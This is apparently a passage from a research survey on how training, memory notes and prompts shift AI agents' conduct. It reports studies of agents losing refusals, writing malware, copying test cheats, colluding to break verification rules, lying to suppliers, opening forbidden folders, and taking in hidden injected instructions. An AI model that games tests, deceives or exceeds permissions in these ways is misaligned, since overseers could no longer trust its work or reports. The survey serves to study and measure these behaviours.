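Models can also become less safe without being shown anything harmful. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents and models that improve by practising on tasks they generate themselves. Some experiments changed the weights, and others changed only the agents' memory or tools.

One of the weight-training methods was Absolute-Zero, in which a single model invents programming tasks and solves them. A Python program checks the answers, and the model receives rewards for correct solutions and for inventing tasks of a suitable difficulty. This resembles learning from a game's score, since a program measures success and no human demonstrates how to achieve it.

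Shao and colleagues compared models with 7 and 14 billion weights before and after this training. After training, the models answered safely less often on tests that included HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful behaviour. The researchers then repeated the training of two 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps, testing them every ten. Safety declined gradually, whereas in another experiment an agent that accumulated memories changed abruptly.

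The self-generated tasks contained no explicitly harmful material. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is shallow because developers add it late, so later training easily wears it away. They also suggest that constant practice in reaching a goal can lead a model to neglect other constraints. Some additional safety training raised one trained model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

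Some of these models were base versions, which had little assistant training to lose. A model that gets better at answering questions in general may also answer harmful ones more fully, and a test could record this as a loss of safety. Training another copy on the same number of ordinary programming examples would help show whether the self-generated tasks made any difference.

SEAgent provides the closest evidence on computer use. It started from UI-TARS-7B-DPO, an early model in the family that later produced UI-TARS-2, and learned to operate software by practising tasks of increasing difficulty. Its training focused on the steps where it had failed. Shao and colleagues tested it on RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks, and found that it had become less safe in most categories.

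The original agent explicitly refused harmful or biased instructions, but after training it carried them out. It also completely lost its earlier caution about clicking on phishing websites. The agent was trained on ordinary software and tested on real computer-use tasks.

But SEAgent was not trained on games, and it lost a restraint rather than acquiring a habit of doing things nobody had asked for. That difference affects which test to use. *OSGuard* (2026) notes that RiOSWorld uses harmful requests and hostile conditions such as phishing and pop-ups, whereas OSGuard's own tasks begin with harmless requests and test whether the agent carries them out safely. A container habit would be more likely to show up in OSGuard's tasks, because an agent that refuses every request to steal data could still copy a list of passwords while renaming a report.

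### How well the evidence applies to games

Even weak spread could matter in practice. Let $p_0$ be the probability that an agent without gameplay training opens a folder it has no need to open, and $p_{\text{game}}$ the probability that the trained agent opens a chest in a game. If $s$ is the degree of spread, from 0 for a habit confined to games to 1 for one that applies equally everywhere, the trained agent opens an irrelevant folder with probability

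$$p = p_0 + s\,(p_{\text{game}} - p_0)$$

With $p_0 = 0.01$, $p_{\text{game}} = 0.7$ and $s = 0.05$, this gives 0.0445. If the agent passes 20 such folders during a job and decides about each one independently, its chance of opening at least one rises from 18% to 60%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $s$ for any gameplay-trained agent.

There are good reasons to think that training on violence and theft in games carries a low risk of changing conduct on other tasks. Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction, including crime novels, war films and game walkthroughs, and they can discuss a bank robbery in a game without recommending one to the user. A player who shoots a bandit in Red Dead Redemption 2 is playing the game as intended. A model that can distinguish this from real violence will probably not treat the recording as evidence of how an assistant should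 behave, just as the educational code apparently did not teach models to harm users.

A model's safety training may do little to confine the container habit to games. The model is likely to recognise a gunfight as part of a game, but searching thoroughly and collecting things for later look sensible almost anywhere and would not conflict with that training. In this respect, the habit is more like the useful reasoning methods in SPIRAL than like the insecure code.

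Knowing that something is only a game also gives a model little protection against the kind of loss seen in SEAgent. Recorded play with instructions mostly shows a player doing what the instruction asks. Refusing is rarely the right answer to "chop down the tree" or "attack the zombie", so a model trained on enough of these examples may become less likely to refuse, even if it never confuses a folder with a chest. Mixing in ordinary data, as the SIMA Team did, may prevent this if that data includes requests the model should refuse.

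The evidence from language models applies poorly to VPT. VPT has no safety training to lose, and it cannot learn that it is an assistant that harms its users, because it has learned nothing about assistants or users. It also has no general concept of a container learned from text. The experiment with the yellow gem suggests that a network like this might still respond to a familiar colour or shape. If VPT were given a desktop to operate, it might click on a grid of icons because the grid resembles an inventory. SIMA 2, Game-TARS and Player-1 started from general models, so they are much better candidates for carrying a habit from a game into office work.

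## Experiments that change memory or instructions but not weights

An agent's conduct can also change while its weights stay the same. This is easier to test than the effects of training, because researchers can run one frozen model on the same task with different notes or instructions. In the notation used earlier, they compare

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p, m, o) \quad \text{with} \quad \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p', m', o)$$

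where the weights $\theta$ and the situation $o$ are the same in both runs, and only the prompt or the memory differs. If conduct differs consistently, the text must be responsible. Most of the notes in these experiments came from programming or customer service and very few from games, so they mainly show how strongly stored text can influence a frozen model.

### Notes from fixing bugs

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a programming agent that summarises its past attempts as strategies for later tasks. (It is unrelated to SEAgent, which operates desktop software.) The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model from Alibaba, and worked on 50 real software bugs for three rounds. They then sent the model 160 requests to write malware, first without the strategies and then with them in the prompt.

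Without the notes, the model refused 159 of 160 requests (99.4%) and produced harmful code for 1 (0.6%). With the notes, it refused 87 (54.4%) and produced harmful code for 33 (20.6%). The other 40 replies received intermediate grades, which are for irrelevant or incomplete code.

As intended, the notes also raised the share of bugs the agent fixed, from 46% to 60%. A developer who looked only at the agent's programming performance would have had good reason to keep them.

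The test changed the prompt as well as the notes. The original prompt described the model only as a helpful coding assistant, while the later one also encouraged it to use strategies from earlier successful tasks. That encouragement may have led the model to treat a request for malware as an ordinary programming task. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat the notes as reference material only, refusals recovered to 66.9%, which suggests that the wording around the notes matters. A control with the same wording and equally long notes on an unrelated subject would show how much of the effect comes from the notes' content.

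A test with another model and another memory system gave a similar result. After Qwen2.5-72B had accumulated memories of programming exercises, its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. Software around a frozen model can also change the model's behavior without storing any experience. In a separate experiment without memory, a program searched for a better sequence of calls to the same model. The winning sequence generated three answers and asked the model to choose between them. The model tended to choose the most complete answer, which for a malware request was often the most harmful, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

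In these cases the agents lost restraint, as SEAgent did after training, rather than gaining new habits. A different set of tests provides evidence that memory makes an agent do things nobody asked for.

### Records of what earned good ratings

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases by hand, ten each for sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each prompt defined success as a high user rating. It then listed how often each available action had succeeded, along with logs of three successes and three failures. The version without memory kept the definition of success but replaced the records with a line stating that there was no memory yet.

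In one service case, a customer asked about the shop's exchange policy. In the records, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explanations of policy 2% of the time. In one log, a customer received a refund without asking for one and gave a rating of 99 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the question about exchanges by refunding the customer's latest order. In a medical case, a user reported a gunshot wound to the chest, and people in the records had disliked being sent to hospital. The same model recommended rest and deep breathing.

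None of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without the records. With them, the models gave 191 unsafe answers out of 280 in one run of the tests. GPT-5 gave 14 out of 40, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 39 out of 40. The definition of success was therefore not enough to cause the unsafe answers by itself, but it probably gave the records much of their influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited both the goal of a high rating and the success rates when it explained the refund.

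In both the unrequested refund and the container habit, an action that worked before replaces the one the task requires. But real records are rarely as one-sided as 99.5% against 2%. A note that searching cabinets had produced some food would influence a model much less, especially if its prompt didn't tell it to collect as much as possible.

The frozen model also affects how much influence the records have. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to call an ambulance, explaining that the poor ratings for hospital visits seemed to come from people whose cases were not emergencies. Across all seven models, 63 of 70 service answers were unsafe, compared with 22 of 70 finance answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that dangerous or illegal requests activate a model's safety training more strongly. This fits the earlier point that safety training may do little against the container habit,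 since opening a neighbouring folder is more like giving an unnecessary refund than mishandling a medical emergency.

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-72B built up its own records while acting as a service agent in 100 simulated conversations. A second model played the customer and another gave ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten questions. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating between rounds 50 and 60.

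Memory can change an agent's behavior this abruptly because one new record can change which action has the highest success rate. Suppose the agent had explained the policy 50 times, with 45 good ratings, and had never given a refund. One well-rated refund would give refunds a recorded success rate of 100%, compared with 90% for explanations. A single training step usually changes a model's probabilities much less. The experiment followed only one model in one setting, with ten test questions at a time, so it shows that a sudden change can happen but not how common it is.

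### The same test on newer models

Several of the same researchers repeated the 40-case test on eleven newer models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the percentage of unsafe answers in each area. The table shows five of the models, with the percentage without memory before each arrow and the percentage with memory after it.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
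|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Kimi K2 | 60 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Models without memory can misbehave, contrary to the earlier finding. In sales, ten of the eleven models gave unsafe answers in 40% to 80% of cases before they had any records, so memory can explain only part of their behavior there. The evidence for memory's effect is much clearer in customer service, where the same ten models went from almost no unsafe answers without records to between 90% and 100% with them.

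Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers with or without the records. This is good evidence that a frozen model can resist bad notes, at least when they are as crude as these. The same memory could be harmless with one model and harmful with another, so the prompted design has no single level of risk.

Text from outside a model can also improve its conduct. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a framework that keeps an agent's core instructions in a file called SOUL, which the agent can edit. The researchers gave four models the file that one agent had rewritten, then tested each on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 on Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 on DeepSeek-V3.2, and by one on each of the other two models.

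The forum's content is a likely reason, since 34 of its 100 most popular posts were about safety. An agent that read looting tips for two days might have ended up with a different file. The experiment also shows that one model can write instructions that affect another. A game habit stored as text could spread this way if developers shared notes or skill libraries between agents. A habit in the weights stays with the model and its copies unless someone trains another model on its output.

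### What a stored tool brings with it

Stored programs can cause harm even if the model has no tendency to cause harm. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write and save a tool, which was then available in the second, more sensitive task. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, with rates ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

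In another example, an agent based on GPT-4.1 had to make a test folder identical to a development folder. It wrote a tool called `sync_directories`, which copies files across and, as this task required, deletes everything that is not in the source folder. Later, a user asked it to update one database settings file in a live system. The agent reused the tool, which could have been disastrous because it would have deleted all the other settings files.

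This qualifies the earlier conclusion that Cradle's store holds skills rather than habits. A function that holds down R does little outside the game. But a game-playing agent might also write a program called `collect_items()` that walks round a room, opens everything and takes the contents. If an agent later adapted this program for files, or wrote a similar one, a request for one report could lead it to copy the whole folder, even if the model's only bad decision was choosing that tool.

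Liu and colleagues found unsafe reuse in 24% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. They also report a rate of zero before the agents had stored any tools, but this is true by definition, because they count only cases where an agent reuses a stored tool. An agent without tools might have written equally unsafe code from scratch. To show that storage causes the harm, an experiment would have to give agents the second task with an empty library and count all unsafe results.

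### Copying a cheat from a shared file

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) more carefully isolates the effect of what an agent reads. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, where each agent was a single session of a released model with fixed weights.

The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. They were instructed not to write special code for the tests and to report any problem that could not be solved as stated. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

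Among agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a file with their teammates' code from the previous round, each entry labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Labeling a cheat "accepted" made agents more likely to copy it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when the file also noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When one sentence in Vaid's instructions told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen any cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team file cheated.

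Vaid offers two explanations. The label may work as permission, or the cheat may show agents a method they would not have found themselves. Many agents copied even rejected cheats, which supports the second explanation. In the container example, permission matters more, since no agent needs a note to learn how to open a folder.

One comparison comes close to testing an agent's own episodic memory. When the file presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, and all 84 did when the file presented it as a teammate's work. An accepted shortcut in an agent's own history can therefore influence it almost as much as a teammate's example.

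The most important question for game habits is whether the effect carries over to a new task. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty team file. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first team file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

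So the tendency carried over much better through the full conversation than through a summary. If this also applies to Cradle, a habit would be strongest while the records of the last five cycles were still in the prompt and would mostly disappear once only the running summary remained. SE-Agent's results suggest otherwise, because its summaries of bug fixing affected how it handled malware requests. One difference is that SE-Agent was told it could use the strategies in its notes, while the notes in Vaid's experiment were a handover from one agent to the next. Neither experiment involved a change as large as moving from a game to office work.

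Results also varied by model. When shown an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. Vaid also used a probe to detect a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and calibrated it so that working alone scored 0 and explicit permission to cheat scored 1. Seeing an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and seeing the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, though the margins of error overlap. The weights were identical in all these cases, so an unusual internal state does not prove that training put a habit in the model.

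Two less controlled reports suggest that such effects also occur outside faulty programming tests. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to redefine symbols so that hard problems became trivial. The system automatically put accepted proofs into a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and some saved it in their own reference files. Others checked the suspicious proofs, warned fellow agents and filed complaints.

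Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a test by the security company Check Point in which an agent needed a file from a forbidden folder to complete a finance report. The correct response was to report that it was blocked. The agent opened the folder in 44% of runs when none of its scripted teammates changed course, and in 98% when eight of them did. Yet when teammates argued directly for breaking the rule, violations fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. A note that describes what others did may therefore be more dangerous than one that recommends it, which is relevant to Cradle because its summaries are supposed to contain descriptions and not suggestions. However, the agent in this test had a reason to open the folder, and an agent with the container habit would not need one.

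### False notes in a Pokémon game

Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini Plays Pokémon, a project in which a developer connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to Pokémon Blue through a framework. The framework kept a map, a list of goals and a summary of the game so far.

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which does not exist in the original. Before its release, Gemini had apparently learned the remakes' solution. It spent many hours looking for the Tea or trying to hand it over.

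The false idea came from the weights, but the framework's notes could preserve such ideas. *Gemini 2.5* reports that misinformation sometimes spread through several parts of the notes, including the goals and the summary, and took a very long time to undo, a problem it calls context poisoning. In one example, the model reasoned that entering and leaving a house might make a guard move away from an entrance he was blocking.

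A simple calculation shows why false notes could last so long. Suppose a false statement appears in $k$ places, each update independently corrects each copy with probability 0.5, and any uncorrected copy is enough to restore the others. The statement disappears only if one update corrects every copy, which has probability $0.5^k$, so the average wait is $2^k$ updates, or 2 for a single copy and 16 for four. The numbers are invented, but a framework that repeats the same information in its goals, summary and plan makes errors harder to correct.

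For a second run, the developer told the model to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. This seems to have worked at least partly, since the model avoided several errors that came from other games. The instruction may also have made the model worse at using correct knowledge. With so few runs, chance could explain part of the difference, but the result fits the idea that a prompt can suppress knowledge from games without removing it from the weights.

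The tea example involved a false belief rather than a habit, and the harm occurred in another Pokémon game. Notes about tea would hardly affect an agent that renames reports. A goal such as "search every room before leaving" might, because searching everything also makes some sense in a folder. A simple experiment would settle this. Researchers would save the notes after a long game, give them to the same model with an office task, and compare its behavior with that of a copy whose notes are empty or come from an equally long office job.

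### When the prompt supplies the game

Instructions can make a model play a game it has never practised. In an early example, *Will GPT-4 Run DOOM?* (2024), Adrian de Wynter had GPT-4 play the 1993 shooter from a few instructions and written descriptions of screenshots. The model opened doors and fought enemies without additional training, and it played better with more elaborate prompts that used several calls to the model. It was following instructions to play a shooter, so its fighting is not evidence of a habit.

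Prompts can also lead to actions that nobody intended. *SysAdmin* (2026), which tested whether models seek power while managing computer systems, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a list of tasks in its prompt as permission to do all of them. After finishing the assigned task, it began the next one without being asked. If a task had a descriptive name, such as "analyze-access-logs", and matching files existed, it inferred what to do. The researchers concluded that this was an error rather than an attempt to gain power.

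This looks much like the agent that renames a report and keeps going, but the cause was a list in the prompt. Anyone attributing extra actions to games must therefore first check the prompt for a more ordinary explanation. Adventure games often show players a list of open quests, and a developer who copied such a list into an office agent's prompt might get similar results.

A prompt can also supply a game's points. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* reports an experiment by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang (2026) in which pairs of agents checked each other's work and earned shared points for correct verdicts. A rule let them approve work only after reading its complete log, but the logs averaged 5,289 characters and an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn. Following the rule therefore meant rejecting good work and losing points. In 94% of the sequences,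 the agents eventually broke the rule together. One model wrote in its reasoning that the instructions required a rejection, but it treated them as a guideline and accepted the work to maximise its reward.

### Models told to maximise a balance

In Vending-Bench 2, a more elaborate game-like benchmark from Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers, and its score is the money left at the end. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the main score is an average over five runs, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000.

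In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017. Radio Royal reports that the model lied and cheated when instructed to "Do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance", with the balance measured after a year. By July, Claude Opus 5 had raised the record for a model working alone to $11,182, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

Andon Labs also runs Arena, a competition in which several models operate rival vending machines and can email one another. In a round on 24 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements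 and lied to suppliers. The $11,182 that the article attributes to this conduct was the model's score when it worked alone. In Arena, it broke more agreements than its rivals but finished second.

These results do not show whether the goal in the prompt caused the lies, though it is an obvious explanation. Testing that would require the same model to run the same business with a different instruction, for instance to earn a reasonable profit while keeping its promises. A profit goal also does not turn every model into a ruthless trader. GPT-5.1 had the same kind of business to run, but Andon Labs found that it did poorly because it trusted its suppliers too much, as Futurism reports. It once paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business.

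For this reason, the vending results are weaker evidence about prompts than the results from Vaid's single added sentence or the ethical statement in the MACHIAVELLI tests, both of which had a comparison. They do show how recent models can behave in long simulated games when they are not trained on the game during the test.

### Habit or reading of the situation

Some of the models seem to have recognised that the business was not real. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote of "in-game time" and called the end of the year the end of "the simulation", according to the fan site Claude World, which quotes Andon Labs. A later Anthropic model, Fable, considered withholding a refund for a defective item because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed, according to AI Engineer's (2026) coverage of a talk by Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs.

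Taken at face value, Fable's reasoning is evidence that the model was responding to its situation rather than acting out of habit. Its reason for withholding the refund was true in the simulation but would be false in a real shop. An agent acting out of habit would withhold the refund whether or not anyone could be harmed.

But stated reasons are not always the real ones. In the Check Point test, the agent never mentioned its teammates in its logs of more than 400 violations, although their behaviour clearly affected how often it broke the rule. A model could likewise keep the money because of a general tendency to do so, and add the remark about the simulation afterwards.

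A model may also correctly recognise a game and then act out of habit, as players usually do, because its training data contains so many games in which cheating a merchant has no consequences. The tendency would then be in the weights, and recognising the game would activate it. GPT-4o's sale of the fake necklace in Dealer's Life 2 could be explained the same way.

Even a pure reading of the situation can cause harm if it is wrong. Let $b$ be the probability that a model takes a real job for a simulation, $p_g$ the probability that it cheats if it believes this, and $p_r$ the probability that it cheats if it believes the job is real. The overall probability is

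$$p = b\,p_g + (1-b)\,p_r$$

With $b = 0.05$, $p_g = 0.6$ and $p_r = 0.01$, this gives 0.0395, almost four times the rate for a model that always recognises a real job. These numbers are only illustrative. Frequent testing could make a model more likely to treat a real job as a test, so $b$ may not be negligible.

As with the necklace, an experimenter could separate the explanations by presenting the same shop to the model as a real business. If the model cheats much less, it is responding to how it interprets the situation. If the rate hardly changes, it has a more general tendency, and the experimenter would still have to show that this tendency came from games. Andon Labs has since had agents run real businesses, where customers can lose money. These tests are more realistic, but they do not replace the controlled comparison, because a real shop differs from a simulated one in many other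 ways.

In the office example, an agent might copy the list of passwords because it has wrongly concluded that the shared folder is part of a test. Clearing its memory would not prevent this, since that conclusion would come from the current screen and the model's weights.

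## Agents that combine gameplay training with prompts and memory

Several recent agents combine weights trained on gameplay with a framework's prompts and notes. A habit can start in one of these and end up in another, so knowing whether an agent is "prompted" or "trained" is no longer enough to determine where its habits are.

### A general model above a trained one

SIMA 2 has to react quickly, so Google DeepMind built it from the small Flash-Lite model. For tasks that need more thought, the SIMA Team placed the larger Gemini Pro above it. Every few steps, Gemini Pro looks at the recent video and writes an instruction, and SIMA 2 carries it out with keyboard and mouse. Gemini Pro also writes a summary, which the software hands back to it at the next call. In the earlier notation, there are now two policies:

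$$i_t \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid p, s_t, v_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid i_t, h_t)$$

Gemini Pro, with weights $\phi$, generates the instruction $i_t$ from its prompt $p$, the summary $s_t$ and the recent video $v_t$. SIMA 2, whose weights $\theta$ were trained on gameplay, generates the action $a_t$ from that instruction and its own short history $h_t$.

Suppose a user asks Gemini Pro and SIMA 2 to fetch a hammer from a hut, and SIMA 2 opens a chest on the way. If Gemini Pro wrote "open the chest", the cause lies in its weights, its prompt or the summary. If it wrote "walk to the table", the likely cause is SIMA 2's gameplay training. The cause is harder to identify if Gemini Pro wrote "look around the hut". The instruction may have been only to look, but the players in SIMA 2's training data may have emptied every chest when they heard those words.

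The habit can also spread from SIMA 2 to Gemini Pro, which observes SIMA 2's actions. If SIMA 2 keeps opening chests unasked and finds food, the summary may record this, and Gemini Pro may start instructing SIMA 2 to open chests. Replacing SIMA 2 with a model without the habit would then leave that record in the summary. The SIMA Team sees an advantage in being able to replace Gemini Pro with newer versions of Gemini, but doing so would not change any habit in SIMA 2's weights.

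In one demonstration, a single remembered instruction changed the agent's later responses. A user told the pair, "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you." When the user later asked it to go right, it went left, and when asked to jump, it stayed on the ground. When the user finally said it had been nice to play, the agent replied that it had not enjoyed itself. SIMA 2 on its own usually follows the immediate task rather than something the user said earlier. The instruction came from a user rather than from play, but a note such as "always check the containers" could persist in the same way.

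### Practice that another model sets and scores

SIMA 2 can also keep training without human players. In the SIMA Team's self-improvement loop, one Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and sets a task that the agent can probably achieve. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts.

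The team first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had left out of SIMA 2's training. On a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, the agent initially succeeded at less than a quarter. After several rounds it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours. The team used the same scorer for training and for these results, so part of the gain could come from learning to do whatever the scorer rates highly. A second test was less exposed to this problem. After practising on tasks that Gemini chose, the agent followed a person's instructions through the early stages of the game and built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

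The team repeated the exercise in Genie 3, a model that generates photorealistic worlds the agent can walk through. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, for example by looking for a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom. The agent's own practice therefore improved its performance in places that looked very different, although most tasks still involved finding the way to something.

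This loop can put a behaviour into the weights that no human player ever showed. The scorer has only the video to go by. Imagine that the agent gathers berries and, in 1% of attempts, happens to open its bag afterwards, so that the berries are plainly visible. Suppose the scorer passes 90% of these attempts but only 60% of the others. If the agent trains only on attempts that passed and copies them exactly, the share $q$ of attempts in which it opens the bag changes each round to

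$$q' = \frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q + 0.6\,(1-q)}$$

The odds of opening the bag grow by half each round. After ten rounds, the agent opens it in 37% of attempts, and after fifteen, in 82%. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only an agent that occasionally opens the bag by accident and a scorer that rates those attempts slightly higher. An agent with this habit might rename a report and then open it to display the contents, which would matter if the report was confidential.

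The scorer can also reduce a looting habit. The SIMA Team's scoring rules include "directedness", which means avoiding unnecessary actions, and the team adjusted the rules until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of videos. If attempts with an unnecessary detour to a chest passed 60% of the time instead of 90%, ten rounds would reduce looting from 30% of attempts to under 1%. The loop is therefore one of the few kinds of gameplay training that directly discourage doing more than the task requires.

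How well this works depends on the scoring and the tasks. An attempt with a detour might score 70 instead of 90 and still count as a success, so training on all successes equally would not reduce the habit. The scorer must also recognise the detour as unnecessary, which is difficult when the task is to gather supplies. In the ASKA run, the team prompted the task-setting model to concentrate on gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building, so much of the practice consisted of collecting things. Through those tasks, the instruction in the prompt helped to shape the agent's weights.

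ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 also learned partly from a scorer of this kind, on open-ended website tasks. UI-TARS-2 itself did the scoring, using the text record of each attempt and the last five screenshots. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, it had a relatively high false-positive rate on 300 human-labelled attempts, meaning that it often passed attempts that had failed. Training still worked, and the researchers found no substantial reward hacking when they inspected the rewards by hand. They suggest this is because a failed attempt still contains many correct steps, which the mistaken reward reinforces. By the same logic, rewarding a successful attempt also reinforces any unnecessary steps in it.

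There is some evidence that this did not make UI-TARS-2 search through things it didn't need. The average number of steps it took on general web tasks fell during training, which the researchers attribute to less unnecessary exploration. But an agent that takes fewer steps on average could still open files it shouldn't.

### From a frozen agent's logs to new weights

A frozen model keeps nothing from play except what the software records. In a benchmark run by Epoch AI, current models play the same game ten times in a row, and only the last two attempts count. When the record of a run gets too long, the software condenses it, and a model can keep specific information only in its notes.

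That changes if somebody trains another model on the record. *Towards General Computer Control* (Tan, Ding and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the Cradle work, proposes using data from the agent's play for purposes including "training better models". The paper does not report doing this, but others have done it with similar agents.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide the best-documented case in *Orak*, a benchmark of 12 commercial games including Street Fighter III, Minecraft and Stardew Valley. They had GPT-4o, o3-mini and other models play through a framework in which the model reflects on its last action, plans and then acts. For each game, they collected more than 1,000 of these sequences and kept about 300 from the highest-scoring attempts. This gave about 11,000 examples, and GPT-4o reworded the prompts to produce ten variants of each. They then fine-tuned two small Llama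 models to reproduce the responses.

The table shows scores before and after this training, as percentages of the maximum. For the 2048 row, the researchers left both 2048 and Super Mario out of the training. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product.

| Test | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Street Fighter III, new situations | 0 → 42.0 | 12.0 → 40.0 |
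| Darkest Dungeon, new situations | 0 → 93.4 | 87.2 → 92.0 |
| 2048 | 0.1 → 2.8 | 0.1 → 3.1 |
| WebShop, easy | 2.7 → 0.5 | 0 → 8.4 |
| WebShop, hard | 1.9 → 0 | 0 → 12.6 |

Training on the recorded play of frozen models also changed how other models behaved in a shopping task that was not a game. The larger model improved, and the smaller one got slightly worse. Park and colleagues attribute the gains within games largely to the models learning to produce valid actions more reliably, and something similar may explain the shopping results. Nobody checked what else the models put in their baskets. The exact figures also deserve caution because the larger model, oddly, did better on the hard version of the task than on the easy one.

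A reflection such as "Mario is blocked by bricks, jump higher" was a temporary note in the first agent's memory. The second agent is trained to produce such reflections, so that habit is stored in its weights. Clearing the first agent's memory afterwards has no effect on the second.

Training on logs selected by game score can strengthen a habit. If looting occurs in 20% of all attempts but in half of the highest-scoring ones, it will occur in half of the training data. Models also learn poor play from their training data. When Park and colleagues trained the larger Llama model on the lowest-scoring attempts instead, its score in Darkest Dungeon fell from 87.2 to 40.0.

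*Learning to Play Like Humans* (2025) describes a smaller case, a framework for text adventures that includes a fine-tuned model. The researchers collected GPT-4o's output in three games, picked out the correct parts by hand and used them to train this model with LoRA. One component's weights have therefore been trained on gameplay, although the agent looks like a prompted framework from the outside. Training on another model's output is an established method. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (2024) lists other language models among the usual sources of recorded play, alongside human experts and leading game agents.

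In developing UI-TARS-2, ByteDance has each version of the agent attempt new tasks and uses the logs to help train the next version. Good attempts go into the fine-tuning data and poor ones into the earlier, broader stage of training, so the team discards none of them. An attempt in which the agent opened unnecessary folders would therefore enter the training data whether it succeeded or failed.

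People also check some of UI-TARS-2's work as it happens. At each step, the model suggests actions, and an annotator either accepts one or enters a better one. The annotator can stop a bad habit this way, but accepting a suggestion is the easiest choice. An annotator in a hurry may well accept an unnecessary action that looks harmless, which returns the model's own tendency to it as human-approved data.

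### One model for games and desktop work

UI-TARS-2 and Game-TARS fit the original distinction worst, because each is a single model that both plays games and operates ordinary software. Their developers combined gameplay and software use in different ways.

The UI-TARS-2 team considered reinforcement learning on all tasks at once unstable and too computationally demanding, so it trained separate copies of the model and averaged their weights, as described earlier. In a side experiment, the team trained one model to search for information through two interfaces, one limited to the screen and one with additional system tools. This model did better with the screen alone than a model trained only on that interface, even though it had half as much training on each. Skills learned through one interface evidently helped with the other. The team regards joint training as the stronger method for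 this kind of transfer and averaging as the one that needs less compute. It is unknown whether habits transfer in the same way, but a developer who chooses joint training for its better transfer has some reason to check.

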